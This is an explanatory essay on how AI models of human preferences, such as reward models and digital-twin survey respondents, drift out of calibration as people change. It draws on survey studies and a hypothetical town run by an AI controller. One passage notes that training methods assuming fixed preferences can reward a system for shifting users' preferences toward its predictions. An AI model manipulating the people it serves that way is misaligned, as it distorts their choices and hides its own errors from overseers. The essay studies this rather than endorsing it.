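# Keeping AI models of human preferences calibrated as people change

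## What a model of people is and why it might need people

A model of people is a learned system that predicts what people would choose, answer or approve. Chatbot developers use such models to score draft replies, market researchers use them in place of some customer surveys, and an AI system with authority over public matters could use one instead of asking the public. But people change, and a model that nobody checks against them can become wrong without any visible sign. The practical problem is how to make those checks. This raises the question of whether an AI system that makes decisions for people would have a reason of its own to let them keep deciding.

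A hypothetical town of 20,000 has handed its services to a controller, an AI system with the power to decide matters that people would otherwise decide themselves. The controller sets bus timetables and library hours using a model of the residents. When engineers built the model, it predicted that 60% of residents would prefer late buses to evening library hours. The engineers asked everyone, and 60% did. Since then, the factory with the night shift has closed, young families have moved into the workers' houses, and many of the older residents have died. Today 40% want the late buses. The model still predicts 60%, so the controller keeps running them and closing the library at five.

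The controller could detect some of this from records, such as those showing empty buses. But nobody can count the people who would have come to the library at seven if it had been open. When the controller has removed an option, it has to ask people about it or offer it again.

The town is fictional, but Bowling Green, Kentucky, is a real one that has used AI to hear from more residents. PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026) reports that it collected input from 8,000 of them for a 25-year growth plan. Their answers reflect what they thought when they were asked, and many of the people who will live with the plan in its last years were not there to answer.

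### Kinds of model

A reward model gives a score to each of several possible answers or actions, and the gap between two scores is a prediction of which one a person would prefer. It learns from human ratings: people see pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, sets out the usual rule for turning scores R into probabilities:

Pr(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

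Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model stops learning when the developer stops adding new ratings. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that developers fit a single reward model to a limited pool of raters at one point in time and then apply it to billions of users, whose preferences differ from the raters' and change as they gain expertise or run short of time.

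A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a described person would. Mother Jones gives the example of a soda company that wants to know how a 50-year-old white man from Oregon feels about cherry cola. The model draws on a large body of text rather than on knowledge of any particular man in Oregon, and that text ends at a fixed date, the training cutoff. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, points out that a model whose training ended just before a major social movement cannot reflect what the movement changed.

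A digital twin is a synthetic respondent modelled on one real person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines its task as answering new questions as that person would, based on their real responses. The amount of data given to each twin varies widely. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin a person's answers to more than 500 questions, which had taken the person 145 minutes on average. The twins in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) had demographic facts and 71 answers from a 2025 survey. A twin can go out of date in two ways, because the language model's training data ends at a cutoff date and the person may have changed since they last answered.

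Some systems do go on learning. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population at Google DeepMind in which every user has a personal assistant. At each step the assistant's picture of the user's values, M, moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values, V:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

If λ is 0.1 and the user's values shift suddenly, the assistant's estimate has moved about 65% of the way to the new values after ten steps. So even a system that observes the user constantly can fall behind if it gives new observations too little weight. *HorizonBench* (2026) found a related problem in actual language models. All 25 models tested did worse on users' preferences that had changed than on those that had not, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

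### Ground truth, calibration and drift

Ground truth is the set of real human choices or answers against which someone checks a model's predictions. A model is calibrated when its predicted shares or probabilities match what people in fact choose: of all the cases to which it gives 70%, about 70% turn out that way. (The literature also uses the word differently. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call it "statistical calibration" when researchers correct a model's estimates with a sample of real people. Rectification is a better name for that, if only to keep the two apart.)

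Drift is change over time in what people want, whether from new values, new circumstances or new people. People's answers can also change without drift. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over sessions spanning up to two weeks. On average, people switched their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Some had come to weigh the patients differently, but others may only have been tired or distracted, so a controller that adjusted to every changed answer would risk responding to noise.

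### Right about the town, wrong about the residents

Calibration promises less than it seems to. Suppose the town has only ten residents. Residents 1 to 6 want late buses and residents 7 to 10 want the library open. Here is how three ways of predicting their choices compare:

| Prediction | Predicted share for buses (true share: 60%) | Residents predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Buses for residents 5 to 10, library for 1 to 4 | 60% | 2 of 10 |
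| Six "buses" and four "library", dealt out at random | 60% | about 5 of 10, on average |
| Buses for everyone | 100% | 6 of 10 |

The predictor that is most accurate about individuals gives the least accurate estimate for the town as a whole. If 60% of residents want buses, a model that gave every resident a 60% chance of wanting them would be perfectly calibrated, but it would contain no information about how residents differ.

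Language models that imitate people have much the same weakness. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each person's answer into the average answer to the question and the person's departure from that average. Across four datasets, the models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the departures. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored higher than the language model in all four. Noise in people's answers explains only part of their poor predictions, because 61% of the variation in departures was stable in the one dataset where the same people answered twice, a median of about four weeks apart.

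Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on people and their digital twins, and found an average correlation of 0.20 between a person's answer and the twin's. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.734 for the same language model with no personal information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports similar results for personality questionnaires, with GPT-4 as a partial exception. These tests used older models, and the strongest current ones may do better, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 in a comparison by Ahn and colleagues.

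How much this matters depends on what the controller is deciding. A bus timetable is one decision for everyone, so a model that correctly predicts what share of people hold each preference may be good enough. The same model could be nearly useless for allocating places in a care home, which go to particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) accordingly treats a model's ability to stand in for people as something to establish separately for each quantity a researcher wants to estimate, so a good result on one quantity does not establish it for another.

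### Where drift comes from

Most methods for aligning AI systems with human preferences assume that those preferences don't change after they are recorded. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects this assumption, and there are at least four reasons to doubt it.

Events change opinions the fastest. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) describes how George W. Bush's approval jumped after the attacks of September 11, and how Democrats and Republicans swapped views of the social network X after Elon Musk bought it. A swap like that can leave the national average almost unchanged while millions of people reverse their opinion. Digital twins can miss simpler shifts too, as they did in a Pew test reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

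People's circumstances change at different times, as one person has a child, another loses a job, and another takes up a new subject and becomes good at it. *PEARL* (2026), which tests a learning method on simulated users, assumes that people go through short periods of rapid change and then settle, and rejects constant drift as unrealistic. This is plausible for one person, though the paper presents it as a modelling choice and does not measure it. It does not hold for a town of 20,000 people, where someone is always going through such a period.

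What a population wants can change without anyone changing their mind, because new people replace those who die or leave. Suppose 60% of the original residents want late buses and only 30% of newcomers do. If 3% of residents, chosen at random, die or leave each year and newcomers take their places, support falls from 60% to about 52% in ten years. Perfectly accurate twins of all the original residents would miss this entire fall, because no newcomer has a twin. Over longer periods, the twins and the population can differ in basic values. Freedman imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded, and had fitted their system to the values of their day. The system would still be applying those values now, though people today would find them repressive.

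The system can also change people's preferences. In Tomašev and colleagues' simulation, the assistant pulls each user towards its existing model of that user, which always describes the past. Unlike the other sources of drift, this influence can make the model look more accurate, because its predictions come true if residents move towards them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want.

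### The question

If people drift, a controller that works from a model of them has a problem, and the problem suggests an argument:

1. A controller that acts on what people want needs accurate predictions of what they want.
2. People drift, so predictions from old evidence lose accuracy, and the controller needs fresh evidence.
3. People's own choices and answers are that evidence.
4. The controller may therefore have an instrumental reason to keep people choosing: a reason to keep the practice because it serves the controller's other aims.

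The argument is attractive because it assumes so little goodwill. It would apply even to a controller that saw no value in self-government, provided its aims depended on knowing what people want. A controller that cared only about avoiding unrest would need to know less, only what people will put up with. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but still holds that the point of polling is to ask real people. That reason applies however good the models become, whereas an instrumental reason for asking people weakens as the models improve. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly held that there would be little case for liberty if anyone were omniscient.

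The argument also has a gap between its last two steps, because "choosing" can mean either ticking a box in a questionnaire or casting a vote that binds the town. A controller that needs evidence might need only the questionnaire. Three answers are possible, and they differ in how much choosing they leave to people.

Simulation may be enough. In 2024 a Harvard political science panel, quoted in Mother Jones, predicted that computers would one day fill out the surveys and humans would fill in the gaps. In the strongest version of this idea, a good enough model could work out how preferences had drifted. It would still need fresh evidence about the world, such as the factory's closure and who had moved in, but it could revise its 60% estimate without anyone asking residents what they want.

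A small sample may be enough to keep the model calibrated. Freedman proposes periodically asking a new group of participants a small subset of the original questions, then refitting only the part of the model that describes how individuals differ. The method has so far been tested only on simulated participants. If it works on real ones, the need for calibration gives the controller in the town a reason to consult perhaps a few hundred residents, but no reason to let the other 19,000 or so decide anything.

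Alternatively, many people may need to keep making decisions themselves. That would be true only if making decisions gave them something that a questionnaire put to a few people cannot capture, which might be experience. Tomašev and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul, warn that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values change. Residents who have not decided a question about their own town for twenty years may have little to tell a pollster about how they would decide one now.

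## Choosing what to check the model against

The town's engineers could check whether the model's 60% still holds by surveying residents, watching what residents do when a choice means giving something up, or bringing a group together to think the question through. Each is a kind of ground truth, and a model can match one but not another.

### Answers, choices and considered judgements

Survey answers are cheap to collect, and they can cover options that don't exist yet, such as a library that stays open in the evening. But they only show how people respond to a particular wording on a particular day, and people may not have had a view before being asked. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that people often answer the same question differently at different times, and that trivial changes to a questionnaire can alter the attitudes they express. They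 argue that people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever one is on their mind. A resident who has just waited an hour for a taxi may choose late buses over the library, but she might have chosen the library if the survey had come while she was helping her son with homework, and neither answer would be a mistake.

A model meant to predict behaviour needs to be tested against choices with consequences, such as how people spend their time and money or how they vote, because people often choose differently when something is at stake. But a choice shows only which of the options available that day someone picked, not why. If a town's late buses fill up, residents may have come to like them, or the only taxi firm may have closed.

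Considered judgements come from people who have had time, information and a chance to hear the other side. If a panel of residents spent a weekend on the transport budget, its verdict would be good evidence of what the town would want if it were better informed. It would be weaker evidence of what the town wants now, because the other residents have not been through the same process. More thought also doesn't guarantee more consistent answers. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, people who took longer over the repeated cases were, if anything, slightly less consistent, even after allowing for how hard they found each case.

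The right check therefore depends on what the model is for. Actual ridership is the obvious check on a ridership forecast, while a survey may be the only practical check on demand for a service the town doesn't offer. Before closing a care home, the engineers might reasonably want to check the model against the panel. Most tests of digital twins use survey answers, so it matters how good a check those answers are.

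### Retest consistency as a ceiling

People sometimes answer the same question differently even when nothing has happened to change their minds. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured this in 53 surveys by asking people the same two-option question twice in one sitting, with other questions in between. On average, 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if people answered at random. Jenke and King also rewrote four questions from a national election survey to meet current best practice, and found no significant drop in instability. They conclude that much of the instability comes from randomness in how people decide. If so, the engineers cannot remove that part by writing better questions.

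This limits what anyone can ask of a model. If residents match their own earlier answers 80% of the time, a model that matches those answers 80% of the time predicts them as well as a second interview would. Researchers therefore treat retest consistency as a ceiling and divide by it:

relative accuracy = model's accuracy / people's retest consistency

A model with 68% accuracy would score 68/80, or 85%.

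A model can score above 100%. Suppose each resident gives their usual answer 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time. Two answers from the same resident match when both are usual or both are unusual, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90% of the time, so it would score 90/82, or about 110%. A score of 100% means that the model predicts a person's answer as well as one of their earlier answers does, which is a useful standard, but a model can do better.

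A more serious problem is that guessing earns credit. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks, then repeated 88 of the questions two to four weeks after people first answered them. They measured accuracy as one minus the gap between two answers as a fraction of the scale's length. On a seven-point scale, an answer that is one point off scores 0.83. An accuracy of 75% therefore means that answers are off by a quarter of the scale on average, not that three in four are right.

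On this measure, people's retest consistency was 81.7% and their digital twins' accuracy was 71.7%, for a relative accuracy of about 88%. But random guessing was 59.2% accurate, for a relative accuracy of 72%. The twins covered only 56% of the distance between guessing and retest consistency.

### What two hours of interview add

The best-known relative accuracy figure comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. Participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test, some experiments and several games played for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers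 gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer as that person. In the study's first version, these simulations reproduced participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own. Toubia and colleagues and many others have quoted this figure.

A revised version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports enough comparisons to show what such a score is made of. The last two columns here follow from its accuracy figures:

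| How the GSS answers were predicted | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed between the commonest answer and retest consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
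| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A method that treats all Americans as identical has a relative accuracy of 75%, and adding age, sex, race and politics improves it by almost nothing. Adding the interviews improves it a good deal, so these twins contain information about individuals. Peng and colleagues had criticized the first version because outsiders could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The revision removed 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions. The interviews still state the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions, according to an estimate in the revision.

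A conventional statistical model did just as well as the best of these twins, reaching 72.6%. It was trained on other participants' answers to the same question and used each person's demographics and other survey answers to predict their response. Engineers who already plan to ask some of the residents a question may not need a language model to predict how the rest would answer.

The games show how much the choice of ground truth matters. Participants decided how much real money to share, entrust or contribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins given interviews and survey answers missed these choices by 0.29 on average. Predictions that used the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues had shown that the twins were informative about people's attitudes, but the twins predicted the same people's choices with money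 no better than an average did.

### How 85% and 0.2 can both be true

The results look much worse in Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, where the correlation averaged about 0.2. The 1,784 participants came from Twin-2K-500, the subjects ranged from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and the researchers registered every outcome in advance. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than personas built from 14 demographic facts (0.748 against 0.746, a difference that chance could easily produce). Random answers scored 0.629. The demographic personas had a lower correlation than the twins, 0.145, so the extra data helped a little to tell people apart.

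The 75% and 85% figures differ partly because the first is a raw accuracy and the second is a ratio. On the original Twin-2K-500 questions, for example, twins built from the same people's answers had a raw accuracy of 72%, which corresponded to a relative accuracy of 88%.

Accuracy measures how close a prediction is to a person's answer, and a prediction near the middle of everyone's answers is usually fairly close. Correlation instead measures whether the people with higher predictions gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might put both at 3, while full twins might put them at 3 and 5. Both methods are equally accurate, since every prediction is one point out, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. In practice, most twins stayed close to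 the typical answer, and their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

There are also two ways to calculate the correlation, as *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) sets out. One takes a single question and compares people. The other takes a single person and compares questions. Suppose two residents rate three proposals out of 7:

| Proposal | Resident A | Resident B | Model's prediction for both |
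|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fire station | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Open the library in the evening | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Double parking charges | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

For each resident, the model's three predictions correlate with the three answers at 0.99 or higher, because everyone likes fire stations more than parking charges. Yet the model's predictions are the same for both residents, so they don't reflect any of the differences between them. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, whereas the first version of the interview study calculated them across questions for each person, which is one reason its correlations were so much higher.

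But some of the disagreement is real. In Park and colleagues' revised study, twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that twins were closer to the uninformed model than to the person. The newer language model may explain part of this difference, though Peng's team did no better when it tried newer models. The questions are at least as likely a cause. The GSS asks about politics, religion and family, which a long interview covers well, while the 19 studies often put people in situations they had not met before. A controller deciding about one town's buses would mostly need answers about unfamiliar situations like these.

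Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found a similar weakness in models that return a probability for each possible answer. They gave 14 such models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and tested the forecasts against each employee's answers to 68 questions about work. Every model's forecasts were worse than a simple tally of how other employees had answered. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend aiming for accuracy about the sample rather than the individual, at least when the model has only a short profile.

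A model's accuracy needs checking question by question, because an average can hide a large error on one of them. Toubia and colleagues offered people an imaginary vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of their digital twins, even though the twins' average accuracy across all the tasks was 72%.

### Separating change from noise

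Repeated answers from real people can show how much they have changed, once the engineers have taken out the noise. Suppose that residents rate late buses from 0 to 100. Each rating is the resident's true opinion plus an error, which may come from mood, distraction or a slip of the finger. When the engineers subtract the first rating from the second, both errors end up in the difference. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

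variance of the difference = variance of true change + 2 × error variance

Some residents answer again after two weeks, and the differences between their two ratings have a standard deviation of 14. After two years, the standard deviation is 20. If nobody's true opinion moved in the first two weeks, that spread is all error:

14² = 196 = 2 × error variance

20² = 400 = variance of true change + 196

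standard deviation of true change = √(400 − 196) = √204 ≈ 14.3

Subtracting the standard deviations directly would give 6, which is far too low. About half of the variance in the two-year differences (204 out of 400) comes from real change. If true changes and errors both follow a bell curve and the average true change is zero, then the best guess about someone whose rating has risen by 20 points is that their opinion has risen by about 10. A model that matched the full 20-point rise would be fitting error as well as real change.

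All of this depends on the two-week figure. If some opinions really changed in two weeks, the engineers have counted change as noise. If the variance of that early change were 20, the two-year figure would be 15.0 instead of 14.3. The same problem affects relative accuracy. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) points out that retest answers include some true change, so they understate how reliable people are. Memory causes the opposite error, because residents who remember their first rating and repeat it make the noise look smaller than it is. If the errors in the short retest's two ratings had a correlation of 0.3, true change would be about 11.0.

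Jenke and King observe that these two assumptions conflict, because a longer gap makes people less likely to remember their earlier answers but gives their preferences more time to change. They add a third assumption, that the people who come back are no steadier than those who drop out. This is hard to guarantee. In the kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed the three sessions the analysis required.

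The town's own question has two answers, and there the noise can hide change as well as imitate it, because a resident who has switched sides may give the old answer by accident. Let r be the share who answer differently after two weeks and d the share who do so after two years. If everyone is equally prone to error, the share c who have really switched is:

c = (d − r) / (1 − 2r)

With r at 20% and d at 32%, c is 0.12/0.6, or 20%. Simple subtraction would have given 12%.

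This correction is unnecessary if the controller only wants the town's overall share, because individual errors largely cancel. On the vaccine question, 45.1% of people refused the first time and 44.8% the second, even though answers across all the repeated questions were far from perfectly consistent. The engineers need the retest to keep models of particular residents up to date, or to learn how many people have changed their minds in each direction.

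They should also retest the model. Language models tend to make synthetic respondents too uniform, and a common remedy is to add randomness or invented life stories. With one model, Bang and colleagues found that personas varied this way were only 33–59% as reliable as people over ten days. A simulated panel would then show about twice as much change of opinion as a real one. If the controller asked its synthetic residents the same questions every month to track drift, much of the change it found would be the model's own noise.

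### How much change lasts

Two measurements cannot show whether a change will last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panels in which the GSS had interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. They compared two accounts of where answers come from:

- Active updating: a person's answer is their previous answer plus whatever has influenced them since. Changes carry forward.
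- Settled dispositions: a person's answer is a fixed tendency plus passing influences. Changes fade.

The third interview distinguishes active updating from a settled disposition. Suppose a resident rated late buses at 40 and then at 60. If she is an active updater, only the 60 helps predict her next answer. If her disposition is settled, the 40 is as informative as the 60, and her next answer will probably move back toward 40.

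Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, the answers fitted settled dispositions better than lasting change. Most of the apparent change was either short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and in public behaviour such as churchgoing, party membership and socialising. It was also more common in opinions on high-profile issues than in private attitudes.

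Yet public opinion as a whole changes. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey say their results broadly support the theory that such shifts come mainly from younger generations replacing older ones. If that is right, re-interviewing the same residents would mostly record random variation in their answers while their opinions stayed the same, and it would miss the newcomers who had changed the average.

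Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, disputes how rarely adults change. The evidence that they rarely do comes from short panels, and longer studies have found shifts in attitudes and values after major life transitions. Using six long-running panels, Lersch argues that early experience has lasting effects but people can still change later. Both positions may be right, because each GSS panel covered only four years, in which many people will not have had a child, lost a partner or retired. Most residents may be settled in most years and still change a good deal over a lifetime. For the engineers, this suggests re-interviewing people after such events, when a new answer is more likely to last.

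It is also less plausible that people have settled dispositions on questions they have never thought about, which is the kind Keswani and colleagues studied. The kidney patients in their study differed in up to eight respects, including years of life to be gained, child dependants, drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices between two patients, and six cases came up twice, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

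The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, which let them see whether the person's apparent reasons had changed as well as their answers. The models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Behind that weak average were quite different people:

- 147 participants were relatively steady in both their answers and their fitted models. Over the sessions they relied more and more on the feature they cared about most.
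- 153 were unsteady in both. They went on using many features, and the weight they gave to each kept shifting.
- The other 104 were steady in one respect only.

Models trained on each person's own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the doubly unsteady group than for the doubly steady group. These errors also grew as participants moved further from the training session, and the increase was clear in three of the four comparisons. All this happened within two weeks, a period over which the change-versus-noise calculation assumes that nothing changes. That assumption may be safe for party loyalty but not for kidney allocation, where people seem to be working out what they think as they answer. The participants were lay people judging invented patients, so doctors with a settled practice might be steadier.

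### Which lasting changes should count

Once engineers have established that a resident's preference has changed and that the change has lasted, they still have to decide whether the controller should act on it. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection or new values, from arbitrary ones that come from fatigue or inattention. This distinction is hard to apply to their own data. The steady participants simplified their reasoning over time, perhaps because they had learned through practice what mattered most to them, or perhaps because they were tired and took a shortcut. The later choices are the better guide if the participants were learning, and the earlier ones are better if they were tired, but the choices themselves are consistent with both explanations.

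Calibration depends on what people actually choose, even when they wish they chose differently, so a model used for prediction should reflect every lasting change. A resident who has become addicted to gambling will go to the arcade instead of the library, and a model that left out this change because he regrets it would be wrong about where he will be on Friday night.

What the controller should provide is a separate question. The gambler may want the town to close the arcade, and there is a good case for giving that wish more weight than his habits. But if only endorsed changes count, someone has to decide whose endorsement matters. A resident who has become religious may hold values that would have appalled her ten years ago. Letting her earlier self veto the change would bind the controller to opinions that nobody now holds, so her present self has to be the one to endorse or reject it.

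The resident also has to decide which changes in preference are legitimate, rather than the controller. A controller that made this decision could dismiss any inconvenient change, often for a true reason, since most changes of mind are partly due to tiredness, fashion or social pressure. It is safer to count a lasting change unless the resident disowns it.

That means asking people about their changes. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people where their answers conflict and collecting reasons as well as choices. An engineer could show a resident both of her ratings and ask which one she stands by and what happened in between. Her reply would be another survey answer, and it would also be noisy. She also couldn't be used in the retest, because her next answer would no longer be independent of the old one she had just seen. The engineers would need to retest one group of residents to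 measure change and interview a different group to explain it.

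## How far models fall behind when people change

If nobody retests the residents, the town's model keeps describing them as they were when it learned from them. Its error depends on both how much they have changed and how wrong it was at the start, and a single comparison with a survey cannot separate the two effects. A test that Pew Research Center published in September 2026 separates them better than most, because Pew asked people and their digital twins the same question twice, three months apart, while opinion was changing.

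### The twins that stayed at 46%

Pew Research Center surveys a standing panel of randomly selected American adults. It had digital twins of panel members retake three surveys from January, March and April 2026, which covered 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people. Each twin's prompt included the demographic facts, the 71 answers from 2025, and how the person had voted in 2022 and 2024. It also included comments on the person that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote in the voice of a social scientist, to describe patterns not stated in the raw answers. The twins answered one question at a time, in Spanish if the person had done so, and their earlier answers stayed in the prompt so that later ones would be consistent. In the main analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated the twins' answers.

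Chapekis and colleagues found that the twins' percentages were off by an average of 12 points across nearly 300 questions, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Asking a language model directly for a population's percentages usually gives more accurate totals than adding up simulated individuals, as Pew acknowledges, but twins make it easier to see which groups a model gets wrong.

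The effect of time is clearest in the question on whether people approved of the job Donald Trump was doing as president:

| Approval of Trump | Early 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 47% | 37% | 34% |
| All twins | – | 46% | 46% |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 84% | 72% | 69% |
| Their twins | – | 88% | 88% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 10% | 6% | 5% |
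| Their twins | – | 7% | 8% |

The twins' estimate was 9 points too high in January and 12 points too high in April. It was close to what Americans had thought at the start of Trump's term, about a year earlier. A controller with no model that reused January's real figure of 37% in April would have been only 3 points off. Subtracting the twins' January error from their April estimate would have given the same 37% (46 − 9 = 37). The twins' estimate had not changed since January, so it added no information to the last real survey.

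Most of the real decline came from Republicans, and by April their twins overstated their approval by 19 points. Drift cannot account for all of that gap, because Republican approval never rose above 84% in the seven times Pew asked the question from early 2025 onwards. If the twins describe Republicans as they were at that peak, 15 of the 19 points are drift and the other 4 are error that was there from the start. National approval had already fallen to 40% by April 2025, so if the model was trained on text from later that year, it had evidence of the decline and failed to use it.

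### Errors that newer knowledge would not fix

Some of the other errors made by Pew's twins do look like the result of old information. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the survey that followed, 36% of adults approved of the American strikes, compared with 48% of twins. Among Republicans, 67% approved, compared with 93% of their twins. The survey also asked about federal immigration officers covering their faces at work, a practice that became controversial that winter. 67% of Republicans found it acceptable, but only 35% of their twins did. The model overstated Republicans' support for the government on one new issue and understated it on the other, so a single adjustment for party loyalty could not have fixed both errors.

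The three surveys included more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before. The twins' average error on these, however, was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed since Pew first asked them. If old information were the main problem, the error should have been larger where opinion had changed more. This test is imperfect, since much of the change may have happened before the model's training ended, but it suggests that the twins would have been far off even if opinion had not changed.

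Many of the twins' answers were nearly unanimous, which also suggests that outdated data alone doesn't explain their errors. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of twins answered that China gains more than the United States from trade between them, which was 56 points above the real figure. Americans probably haven't agreed that widely about trade with China at any recent date. Similarly, 88% of twins answered that India had been growing stronger, compared with 30% of people. The twins also tended to avoid the ends of a scale. When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Trump, 40% of adults answered "not at all well", but only 3% of twins did.

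Pew Research Center also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1 playing the same 6,700 people. Its average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, and it tended to give extreme answers rather than moderate ones. All of its simulated respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 69% of real adults. Opus came within a point of the real figure. On whether most big problems have clear solutions, GPT-5.1's figure was 57% against a true 56%, while Opus was 31 points too low. The two models got almost entirely different questions right. Different training cutoffs may explain some of the disagreement, but a cutoff would not make a model's answers generally moderate or extreme.

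At least one of the two models came within five points on some of the January questions, including presidential approval, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026). One accurate estimate is weak evidence that a model can follow changes in opinion, because a model whose estimate never changes will still be right whenever opinion happens to match it. Newer, stronger models may make smaller errors.

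### Old answers, later questions

Pew's twins had fairly recent data on each person. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used older data from the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households. They built each twin from answers a person gave before 2023 and scored it on answers the same person gave later. In one of their two tasks, the twins of 500 people drew on one-off surveys from before 2023 to predict those people's 2023 answers to the panel's regular surveys, on subjects such as health, work and politics. The twins ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

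| What the model had to go on | Exact matches with people's 2023 answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (GPT-5.4 only) | 48% |
| 34 background facts, such as age and income | 49–52% |
| Background facts and earlier answers | 50–54% |

For each model, the earlier answers added at most 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points to what it achieved with the background facts.

The study cannot show whether these scores are low because people have changed since 2023. The twins' earlier answers were to different questions from the ones they had to predict, so a wrong prediction might mean that the person had changed or that the twin had never had the relevant information. To isolate drift, researchers would need to score the same twins on the same questions twice, once just after collecting the data and again some years later.

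The study is more informative about where twins can be trusted. They came closest to people's answers on family and household, on politics and values, and on religion and ethnicity. Jia and colleagues suggest that background facts give away much of the first, and that people's views on the others are fairly stable. The twins did worst on personality and on social life and leisure, which depend more on experience and self-assessment. Accuracy varied little by sex, age or stage of family life. (The study did not compare political parties or racial groups, where Pew found its largest errors.)

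The best predictor of a twin's accuracy was how much people's answers to the question varied. Twins were most accurate when nearly everyone gave the same answer, and for people who usually gave common answers. This is a weakness in a tool for tracking change, because new opinions start out rare. For example, the twins of the first few residents to want the library open in the evening would be the most likely to be wrong.

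The earlier answers were more useful for estimating how a whole group would answer than for predicting each person's answer. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between the distribution of the twins' answers and that of people's answers, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.53 when the model had no personal information and 0.30 for the best twins. Old survey data would therefore help a town estimate what share of its residents prefer late buses much more than it would help the town identify those residents.

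### Missed trends and invented ones

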